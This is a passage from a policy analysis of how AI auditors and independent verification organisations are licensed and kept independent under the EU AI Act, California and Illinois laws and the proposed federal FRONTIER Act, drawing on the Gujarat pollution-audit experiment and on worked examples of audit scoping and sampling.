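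The EU AI Act builds on the same chain. An organisation that wants to become a notified body goes through the following steps:

1. It applies to the notifying authority in its member state and lists the types of AI system it wants to assess. It attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body if it has one, or other documents if it does not.
2. The authority checks its legal status, independence, staff, procedures, security and insurance.
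3. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within two weeks, the organisation can start work. Without an accreditation certificate, the wait is two months.

The other countries' right to object matters because a notified body in one member state can assess products for sale in all of them. Without that check, organisations could apply to the most lenient authority. The Act also requires a notified body to keep enough expertise in-house to judge its subcontractors' work. The FRONTIER Act would hold an IVO responsible for its subcontractors' work but has no equivalent rule on in-house expertise. Congress could usefully add one.

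Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. They do not assess frontier models in their own right.

### One application under two laws

Suppose a nonprofit called Kestrel applies to both California and the Under Secretary in 2028. It has 12 researchers. Seven test whether models can help with biological weapons, and five test whether they can help with cyberattacks. Its income is $9 million a year, including $2 million from advising AI start-ups that it would never audit. Assume that Congress has passed the July text and that California has adopted only the minimum criteria in SB 813.

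| Kestrel's application | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and published tests for biological and cyber risks | Pass | Pass |
| No method for testing whether a model could escape its developer's control | Probable pass: the law has no list of risks that every IVO must cover | Fail: this is one of the bill's catastrophic risks |
| $2 million a year from start-ups it does not audit | Pass: it must be independent of the company it assesses | Probable fail: it must be independent of the AI industry |
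| No procedure for prescribing and checking corrective action | Pass: the law does not require one | Fail |
| A promise to "review methods regularly" | Pass: it must report changes once a year | Probable fail: the plan must explain how methods will keep pace |

California designates Kestrel, but the Under Secretary refuses it a federal licence. To get one, Kestrel would have to write two new procedures, find a subcontractor that can test for loss of control, and probably give up 22% of its income.

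The federal refusal is partly reasonable, because an IVO cannot judge a developer's safeguards as a whole if it ignores one of the main risks. But the refusal would keep a strong biology team from holding a licence when such teams may be scarce. The bill does not provide for a licence limited to one kind of risk, though the Under Secretary might be able to create one by regulation. Kestrel could work without a licence as a subcontractor to a licensed IVO, but the same conflict-of-interest rules would apply, so it might still have to drop the start-ups.

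An applicant could also pass the federal test and have trouble registering in California. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation that does only adequacy assessments does not fit that definition. A later clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law, so the agency would probably accept the application, but it should make this clear in its criteria.

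### The accountants' exemption

AB 1405 requires accountants to register like other auditors. But a licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows the profession's own rules counts as meeting the Act's requirements on what an audit report contains and on independence, objectivity and competence. Those rules include California's accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates.

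Some of this is justified. Unlike many AI evaluators, accountants have licences they can lose, standards for evidence and long experience of checking whether a company does what it claims. In the earlier example, an accounting firm would probably handle models A and C better than a safety laboratory. It would compare the test dates with the release dates, check that nobody had altered the logs and keep a record that another auditor could follow.

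Auditing Model B requires other skills, because the auditor has to judge whether the extra training could have changed the model's ability to help with a weapon. An accountant cannot judge this without someone who understands machine learning. The profession's attestation standards require a team to have competence in the subject or to bring in specialists who do. Under the exemption, a team therefore still needs to know about AI, but an accountancy board judges whether it knew enough.

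The exemption also seems to cover any new competence standards the agency adopts. If the agency later required every audit team to include someone with two years' experience testing frontier models, a safety laboratory would have to comply, but an accounting firm could argue that the Act already treats it as competent. The legislature should keep the exemption for independence and reporting, where accountants' rules are at least as developed as any in AI, and remove it for technical competence.

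SB 813 gives accountants a smaller role. A summer version of the bill would have reserved one seat on a new seven-member standards commission for an accountant, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission, and the groups that will advise on IVO criteria must include AI engineers and safety experts but need not include accountants. That makes sense, because IVOs will assess risks as well as controls.

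### Arguments over licensing

#### Delay

If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no deadline for deciding applications. If the first licence came nine months after the August deadline, in late May 2028, very large developers would then have a year to retain an IVO, so the first assessments might not begin until May 2029. If no applicant qualified, the duty to retain an IVO would never start.

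This is a serious problem, but most of it comes from tying the duty to the first licence. Congress could set a fixed start date and let the Under Secretary issue one-year provisional licences to applicants that pass a competence exam but have gaps in their plans. A government institute could assess developers that still have no IVO.

Requiring audits without licensing auditors would be faster, but developers could also object that the auditors are unqualified. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wrote a letter opposing AB 1405 that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors need certification, clear standards and legal accountability. If legislators accept that argument and wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, few firms will invest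 in becoming qualified. Licensing rules that fix a date for the first audits would give firms a reason to invest.

#### Entrenched incumbents

A large accounting or consulting firm can spend a year preparing a licence application, but a group of ten researchers may not be able to. Once licensed, the large firm also benefits from rules that keep others out. The bill would require the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. These reports would help Congress notice the problem but would not solve it. Licences for single risks would help more, because Kestrel could then compete on biology alone. An exam would also help more, because a small expert team can pass one without a large department for writing applications.

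Large firms would have an advantage even without licensing. A developer that could hire any auditor might well choose a well-known firm, because that reassures investors whether or not the firm has expertise in AI.

#### Frozen methods

An IVO may keep using an outdated test because the test is in its approved plan. The bill partly deals with this. The plan must explain how methods will keep pace with the technology, the Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete, and an IVO that departs from its plan loses its licence only if the departure materially impairs its work. But the bill has no procedure for amending a plan. If Kestrel developed a better biology test in March, it would have to guess whether using the test would put its licence at risk.

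The Under Secretary could fix this by letting IVOs change a method on 14 days' notice unless the department objected. The IVO could run the old test alongside the new one for one reporting period, so readers could tell whether a better score came from a safer model or an easier test.

In California, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the summer version of SB 813 partly because a standing commission could update standards without new legislation. The Chamber of Commerce replied that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The final law partly addresses both points by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and consult working groups.

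#### Several approvals for the same work

TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that states would develop incompatible frameworks and pointed to separate efforts in Ohio and Connecticut. An auditor working nationally might need a number from California, a federal licence and accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, which should reduce the duplication. An authority could go further and accept another authority's tests of the same skill, while still testing for anything they left out.

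#### Where a licence is worth it

The case for a licence is strongest for adequacy assessments. They depend on expert judgement, and a regulator may not discover that an assessor was incompetent until a model has caused harm. A compliance auditor's mistakes are easier to find, because someone else can check the same logs. For compliance auditors, a compulsory register with an entry exam would probably be enough. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2029 to add an exam to California's register, if its power to set standards of competence allows it to require one.

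## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

An auditor that passes every competence exam may still go easy on the company it audits, because that company usually pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

Suppose an imaginary firm, Heron, audits Alder, the largest developer in the earlier example. Heron makes a profit of $400,000 a year from the work and hopes to keep it for five more years, which would bring in $2 million. It expects a 90% chance of keeping Alder after a clean report and a 50% chance after reporting a serious breach. Reporting the breach would therefore cost Heron about $800,000 in expected profit. If the accrediting authority caught Heron filing a false report, Heron would lose its accreditation and $8 million in future profit from all its clients. A false report therefore has the higher expected profit if the chance of being caught is below 10%.

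A regulator can take away Alder's power to replace Heron, so that honest reporting no longer costs Heron $800,000. It can also make a false report more likely to be discovered. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made both changes.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to undergo a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. At the price plants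 paid, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

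- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

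Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but in the back-checks only 41% were. Auditors also favoured numbers just under the limit, which look compliant without looking suspiciously good. Of their particle readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

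The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still cheated, as 39% of their particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

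Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

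The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest audits changed behaviour at these plants, where the regulator was most likely to punish what the audits revealed. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

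The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep lying if nobody checked the work, and with back-checks alone, auditors could still attract clients by being known as lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but other changes at that time could have contributed.

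Gujarat's regulator later adopted parts of the system. It changed its audit rules in 2015 to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong. 3ie (2019), a development organisation that helped fund the study, reports that the regulator also adopted the recommendation to pay auditors a fee set in advance.

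#### How much applies to AI

The experiment is the best evidence available, but an AI regulator that copied it would probably not get the same 80% cut in false reports. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. An AI regulator might have six developers and five qualified auditors. With so few audits, the regulator could not tell statistically whether an auditor was lenient, and a developer could often guess which auditor it would get.

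AI audits are also harder to repeat than chimney measurements, which a second engineer can redo ten days later. A second auditor can check the dates that show model C's weapons test took place after its release, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether model B needed a second test. In that case, a bonus for matching the back-check would reward them for guessing each other's opinion.

An AI auditor needs more time to learn a developer's systems than an environmental auditor needs to learn to sample a factory's wastewater. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in financial audits and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They also think reputation may do more to keep an auditor honest in a market with few firms, though they note that it was not enough in the United States.

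AI auditors may also file false reports at a different rate from Gujarat's auditors, who were selling reports for less than an honest audit cost. Nobody has measured that rate for AI auditors. If most are already honest, making them more independent would achieve less.

The old Gujarat system had certification, a limit on how long a firm could audit one plant, and a threat to disqualify dishonest auditors. These rules failed while plants still chose and paid their auditors and nobody routinely checked the results. Illinois SB 315 also lets the audited company choose and pay its auditor, and it has neither certification nor a time limit.

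#### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies whose debt they rate often pay them. In a 2011 study described by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the example of Heron, whose temptation grows with the value of the client.

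Griffin and Tang studied a single agency. Its internal surveillance team judged certain complex securities more accurately than its business-side team, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. An audit firm could therefore benefit from having someone with no role in winning clients review each report. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so both are weaker evidence than the experiment, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to Gujarat or to small firms.

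### The remedies and the laws that contain them

The American laws and the federal bill mostly contain the milder remedies. In the table, "left to regulations" means the Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include the remedy in them.

| Remedy | SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | SB 813 (law; criteria due by 2028) | AB 1405 (law; registration from 2029) | FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors (bill) | FRONTIER Act, IVOs (bill) |
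|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee that depends on the result | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Yes | Left to regulations |
| Ban on financial interests | Yes, in both directions | No flat ban; IVOs must manage conflicts | Yes, if likely to impair independence | Yes, in both directions | Left to regulations |
| Limits on job moves | No | No | Yes, but narrow | No | Left to regulations |
| Separation of advice from audit | No | No | Auditors may not evaluate their own work | No | Left to regulations |
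| Rotation | No | No | No | No | Left to regulations |
| Assignment by the regulator | No | No | No | No | Perhaps, for extra assessments |
| Pooled funding | No | No | No | No | No |

#### Fees and financial interests

A ban on result-dependent fees stops Alder from offering Heron a $500,000 bonus for a clean report. Heron would still expect to lose $800,000 from future contracts if it reported a breach, because the ban does not cover those contracts.

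The ban on financial interests in Illinois's SB 315 has another gap, because the Act does not define "financial interest". Shares and loans clearly count, but a consulting contract may not. If Heron earned $2 million a year from auditing Alder and $20 million from advising it on taxes and software, it would risk losing far more than its audit fee by giving Alder an unfavorable report. Illinois should state that fees for other services count as a financial interest, or cap them at a small share of the audit fee.

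Disclosure can partly fill the gap. SB 315, like the FRONTIER Act, requires the audit report to list the audit team's conflicts of interest. Readers could then give a conflicted team's report less weight, but the developer would still have met its legal duty by commissioning it.

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates. According to the text on GovBuddy, California's agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency should treat heavy reliance on one client as dependence. For example, it could refuse to designate an IVO that earned more than 25% of its income from a single developer, except in the IVO's first two years, when it may have only one client.

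#### Job moves

An auditor who hopes to work for the auditee may write a lenient report. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of completing an audit, but legislators dropped that ban before enactment. The final text, as CalMatters gives it, only bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee while they are taking part in the audit. Heron's lead auditor could therefore apply for a job at Alder as soon as the audit ended.

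Legislators kept a 12-month rule for moves in the other direction but narrowed it. Heron may not assign someone to audit Alder if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked there with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Under this rule, a manager who ran Alder's weapons tests until June 2028 could join Heron and start auditing Alder's 2028 records in July 2029, even though half of those records would date from the manager's own time at Alder. The Act's general ban on relationships that impair independence might prevent this, but it would be simpler to bar anyone from auditing a period in which they worked for the auditee.

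The agency may be able to fix both rules without new legislation, because registered auditors must follow any further independence standards it adopts. But a company could object that the agency was restoring a ban that legislators had removed. The accountants' exemption would probably apply to the new standard too.

Few people have the skills to audit frontier models, and some of them would refuse audit work if a long ban on joining the companies they audit closed off other jobs. A 12-month ban for lead auditors and anyone who can change the findings seems reasonable. Junior staff who collect records could have a shorter one.

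#### Advice and audit

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed or operated for the auditee. If Heron wrote Alder's procedure for testing models before release, it could not audit that procedure. This rule deals with the most obvious problem, that Heron would have to admit its own mistakes. It does not specifically prevent Heron from auditing a procedure it neither designed nor operated while earning $20 million from Alder for unrelated advice, though the general ban on business relationships that impair independence might.

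Auditors also give useful advice during an audit. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act both have the auditor recommend ways to improve compliance. The bill would have an IVO recommend corrective actions and then judge the developer's response, so the IVO could end up evaluating its own advice. The regulator could limit this by having the IVO specify the result it wants, such as a filter that blocks 99% of a set of dangerous requests, and letting the developer choose how to achieve it.

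#### Rotation

Rotation can mean changing the people who lead an audit or changing the whole firm. Only changing the firm removes its hope of keeping the client. When Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of mandatory rotation of companies' auditors, but Congress left it out of the law.

Rotating auditors is a weak safeguard on its own. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a plant, but they still had a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency could help them win the next plant's business. In AI, a new audit firm might spend months learning a developer's systems, and if only three firms were qualified, each would soon return to its old clients.

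It works better with a fixed term. A developer could appoint an auditor for three years and dismiss it early only for misconduct that the regulator confirms. After the term, the developer would have to wait three years before hiring the same auditor again. Heron could still lose future work elsewhere if it gained a reputation for strictness, but it wouldn't have to worry about yearly renewal and would have time to learn Alder's systems.

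### Taking the choice away from developers

Having the regulator assign auditors goes further than rotation, because auditors can no longer win clients through a reputation for leniency. None of the four measures provides for assignment in ordinary audits. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act comes closest, with a clause that would let the Under Secretary require "a licensed IVO" to prepare an extra assessment report. If that phrase covers IVOs other than the one the developer hired, the Under Secretary could choose a different IVO to check a suspicious result. The rules should make clear that the phrase includes those other IVOs.

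For ordinary audits, a regulator could use this procedure:

1. Each accredited auditor declares its clients, funders and investments, and where its staff used to work.
2. The regulator removes auditors with a conflict or without the right skills, and publishes the remaining names.
3. It draws one at random, with a greater chance for auditors that have more capacity.
4. The auditor serves for three years at a fee the regulator has set.

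Developers could manipulate the second step. If Alder feared a strict auditor, it could offer that firm a lucrative consulting contract, creating a conflict of interest that would remove the firm from the draw. With five qualified auditors, two such contracts would leave three. The regulator could prevent this by barring accredited auditors from selling any other services to frontier developers.

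#### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a proposal from September, would have a new federal body assign the auditors. The clearinghouse would sit between developers and auditors and do four things:

- oversee auditing firms, with direct government involvement
- accredit them against minimum standards
- fund auditing, including new firms, through fees that developers opt in to paying
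- assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary

The proposal is partly modeled on the auditing of public companies, where an independent board, itself overseen by the government, supervises the auditors. It also responds to the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* decisions, which the Federation of American Scientists argues have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If agencies can no longer do neutral technical oversight as well themselves, they could still supervise private auditors who do.

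The opt-in fee is the weakest part of this plan. If six developers each paid $15 million a year, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the budget after a harsh report. The clearinghouse would then have the same problem as Heron, with fewer clients. Congress could avoid this by making both the fee and the assigned auditor compulsory for every developer the law covers.

Political influence is another risk. If partisan pressure on agencies is growing, a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face it too. An official might assign a lenient auditor to a company the administration favoured, or a hostile one to a critic. A public random draw would leave less room for this, but officials could still influence which auditors gained accreditation, so the body that accredits auditors should probably not also assign them.

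Developers might also object to losing control over who sees their secrets. An assigned auditor could have worked for a rival the year before and might have weaker security than the firm the developer would have chosen. Developers should be able to challenge an assignment on stated grounds, such as a security failure, and the regulator should decide within two weeks. They should not have an unrestricted veto, because they would use it to reject the strictest auditor.

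Some advocates of outside verification want verifiers to keep competing for clients. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a fathomai newsletter post promoting the IVO model, describes a system in which government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licensed organisations compete to verify them. AI companies that opted in would get a trusted signal and more legal clarity. But they would still choose their verifiers. Charlie Bullock predicts that self-certified evaluators would race to offer cheap, undemanding audits, and licensing alone might not prevent this. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly.

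#### Pooled money without assignment

A regulator could also pool the money first and decide later how auditors are chosen. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an industry fund run by an independent nonprofit, with input from companies and civil society. This structure is partly a response to antitrust law, since competitors that pool money may be suspected of collusion. The plan cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran. To qualify for funding, assessors would need, for example, a record of red-teaming and strong internal security.

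Pooling alone would do little for compliance audits. If Alder still picked its auditor each year, Heron would lose the same $800,000 by reporting a breach, regardless of who paid the fee. The fund would be more useful for research that no developer wants to pay for, such as testing whether existing audits miss serious problems.

Once there are at least four or five qualified firms, the best arrangement for compliance audits seems to be a compulsory fund combined with assigning auditors at random for three-year terms. With fewer firms, the regulator should appoint auditors directly and publish its reasons, because choosing at random between two firms adds little. For adequacy assessments, the regulator may have to choose assessors suited to the risks, even in a larger market.

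### Ties special to AI

Assigning auditors to companies would not remove the ties they already have. Many of the people best able to audit frontier developers used to work for one. In January 2026, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported one prominent example. Former employees know where to look and which excuses to doubt, but they may also have friends or job prospects at their old company, or own shares in it.

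#### Former staff and their shares

Shares in private AI companies can be hard to sell, so a former employee may keep them for years. An auditor who earns $200,000 a year and still owns $3 million of Birch shares would lose $150,000, or nine months' pay, if a bad report cut Birch's value by 5%. The auditor would also have a reason to be too harsh on Birch's competitor, Alder. SB 315 bans financial interests between the developer and the "third party" it hires, but "third party" may mean only the audit firm. In that case, the auditor's shares might appear in the report's list of conflicts without disqualifying anyone. The regulator should bar people who hold shares in any frontier developer from working on these audits until they sell.

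Independence rules should be more lenient about past employment. Suppose nine of Heron's 20 auditors once worked for frontier developers, including three who left Alder within the past year. A one-year ban on auditing a former employer would keep those three off the Alder team and leave 17 available. A three-year ban on anyone from the industry could remove all nine. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to check that their personnel and leadership are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary should not interpret that requirement as a ban on everyone with relevant experience.

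#### Shared funders

An evaluator and a developer may depend on the same investor or foundation. Kestrel, the nonprofit in the earlier licensing example, might get 40% of its income from a foundation whose wealth is mostly in Birch shares. SB 315's ban would probably not apply, because Birch and Kestrel would have no financial interest in each other. But a damning report on Birch would hurt Kestrel's main funder.

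The rules for IVOs come closer to dealing with this. Under SB 813, an IVO must report each year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and the Government Accountability Office would examine their independence from the industry every year. The IVOs' reports should also include any large stakes their funders hold in AI developers. They should count free computing power and model credits as income, since a small evaluator may need them as much as cash.

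#### Dependence on access

Evaluators need access to developers' models, including unreleased ones, for research and other work. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator with three weeks of early access and give a critical one three days. The critical evaluator would publish less, attract fewer clients and have less work to show an accrediting authority. No money would change hands, so rules on fees and financial interests would not apply.

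SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act give the auditor a right to the materials it needs for the audit, but neither gives other evaluators a right to early access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune. A regulator could build on this by requiring each developer to offer every accredited evaluator the same models, for the same length of time and on the same terms. A developer that refused or withdrew access would have to send the regulator its reasons in writing, and the regulator could compare the date of the refusal or withdrawal with the dates of the evaluator's critical reports.

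## Carrying out the audit

Suppose Alder is the developer that released models A, B and C in the earlier example, and Heron audits Alder's 2028 conduct under Illinois SB 315. Heron does most of the work in January and February 2029. The evidence it needs could be in test logs, in the memories of Alder's staff or in the models.

### Agreeing the scope

The audit starts with a written agreement on the period, models, subsidiaries, contractors and versions of Alder's framework that Heron will examine. SB 315 lets Alder change its framework during the year, so Heron needs a dated copy of every version to judge each release by the rules that applied at the time.

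Alder cannot use the agreement to drop a legal duty. Section 10 of the Act covers all of its frontier models, including the ones that only its own staff use. But the agreement could still steer Heron towards the best-run parts of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one part of it. At Alder, this could happen in several ways:

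- Heron examines the main chatbot and misses a preview version for business partners that has weaker filters.
- Heron tests a model with one set of filters and tools, and Alder changes them a week later.
- The model refuses harmful requests in a single chat, but completes them in pieces once Alder connects it to other software as an agent.
- The public product is secure, but Alder keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected research server. A thief could copy them and run the model without any filters.

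The best evidence for setting the scope is an inventory of every model Alder trained, used or released in 2028. Heron can compare this inventory with Alder's computing records. If 9% of the year's training computing doesn't match any model on the list, Heron should find out what Alder used it for. The agreement should also let Heron widen the audit when it finds something unexpected.

### Turning promises into checks

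A developer's safety framework is usually too general to audit as written. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes three ways to deal with this. A reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The developer or a contractor can translate the promises into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Or the reviewer can grade the maturity of the developer's processes on a scale from improvised to excellent. Controls suit a legal audit best, because the auditor has to say whether the developer complied.

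Heron could turn Alder's promise of a weapons test before every release into four checks.

| Check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a weapons test before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| They tested the same version that Alder released | Yes | No | Yes |
| The score was below Alder's limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A named manager saw the score before approving the release | Yes | Yes | No |

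Model C fails two checks. Model B fails one, which is a breach only if the framework treats the retrained version as a new model. Heron should settle that question in writing before it examines the logs. Once both sides know the results, Alder will prefer the interpretation that makes it compliant, and Heron will know which answer its client wants.

A badly written control can be as useless as a vague promise. One sample control from Homewood and colleagues requires a company to designate two people to monitor a model's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. A company could pass by naming two people who never read it. A better control would require the two people to review the safety case within 10 days of each release and keep dated notes. If Alder writes the controls, Heron should be free to reject them or add others.

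#### A dispute over one phrase

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the company's first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

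OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it released with the model, so it explained the rule as it applied it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

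An auditor in this position could look for drafts and emails from when the company wrote the rule, to see what the company meant by it. The auditor should also ask for the evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since OpenAI's reading depends on that claim. If the meaning is still unclear, the auditor should report the result under each reading and say that the framework does not settle which is right.

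Such disputes will probably be common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not always make clear who has the authority to decide. A regulator could reduce disputes by requiring developers to define "model", "release" and "test" before the audit year begins.

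### Obtaining the records

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four kinds:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers. These identify who is responsible for a task, but not whether anyone did it.
- **Procedural:** process documents, internal reports and approval emails. An auditor can use these to confirm that a process exists and to trace particular decisions.
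- **Operational:** interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. These reveal what staff do in practice.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs and access to the models. With these, the auditor can compare the company's claims with its systems.

Heron needs all four, but should give the most weight to records a computer made automatically at the time, because Alder's staff had no chance to word those for an auditor.

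Heron should ask Alder for a complete list of release decisions and choose which ones to examine, because if it asks for "examples", Alder can send its ten best. Heron should then compare the list with one that different staff keep for a different purpose, such as customer billing. If a model appears in the bills but not in the list, Alder may have released it without a safety review.

Some records may never have existed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes incomplete documentation and poor logging as major obstacles to AI audits, and attributes them partly to AI developers often regarding documentation as slow and optional. A missing log does not prove that Alder skipped a test, but Heron cannot count it as evidence of compliance. The regulator should specify in advance which records developers must keep.

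#### How many records to check

Heron can check every decision about the three main models. But suppose Alder made 2,000 release decisions in 2028, counting updates, versions for particular customers and models for its own staff. Heron has time to examine only some of them.

Suppose also that 2% of the decisions, or 40, broke the rules. Each decision Heron picks at random has a 98% chance of having followed them, so the probability that a sample of *n* decisions contains no breach is about 0.98ⁿ.

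- For a sample of 50, the probability is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.
- For a sample of 150, it is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05.

If Heron sampled 50 decisions, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong at a company with 40 breaches. Even the figure for 150 is optimistic, because it assumes that Heron recognises every breach it looks at. If Heron recognised only 60% of them, like the poor auditors in the earlier exam example, the probability that it would miss every breach in a sample of 150 would be about 0.16.

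The calculation also fails if Alder chooses the sample or can guess it in advance. Heron should draw the sample itself, after Alder hands over the full list. It should separately examine the decisions most likely to be bad, such as releases that managers approved on the day of a deadline, and keep those results out of its estimate of the overall breach rate.

### Rights of access and their limits

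An auditor can do all this only if the developer has to cooperate. The table compares Illinois SB 315 with the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill.

| | SB 315 auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must provide | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published under the Act | The same, plus records, staff and systems, in good time | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, in good time after a request |
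| What security limits may protect | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety | The same | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| What limits the developer may impose | Examples include bans on taking notes or copies, reading on the premises only, and confidentiality rules | The same | Reasonable limits that are "narrowly tailored" to their purpose |
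| Must the report describe limits on access? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, if they are material |

SB 315 mentions materials but not staff or systems, so a developer could argue that it does not have to allow interviews. Heron could reasonably reply that the Act requires it to assess Alder's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, and that it could hardly do so from documents alone. Illinois should still add staff and systems to the list, and set a deadline for answering requests.

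The security limits could also obstruct an audit. If Alder let Heron read its logs but banned notes, Heron would have to compare 150 release decisions from memory. A ban on keeping copies would also prevent anyone from later repeating Heron's work to check whether Heron reported truthfully. Alder could instead keep Heron's notes, along with a copy of everything Heron read, in a sealed file on its own premises. Heron would keep only an index and a digital fingerprint of each document, which would reveal any later change to the document.

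The bill's rules for IVOs are better because they require the limits to be narrow and the reader to be told about any that mattered. Congress should apply both requirements to compliance audits. Neither SB 315 nor the bill has a quick procedure for settling disputes over access during an audit. The regulator could appoint someone to decide them within five working days.

### The developers' concerns and the auditors' reply

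The leading AI developers set out their approach to outside checks in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which their industry body published that August. It describes three uses for outside assessors:

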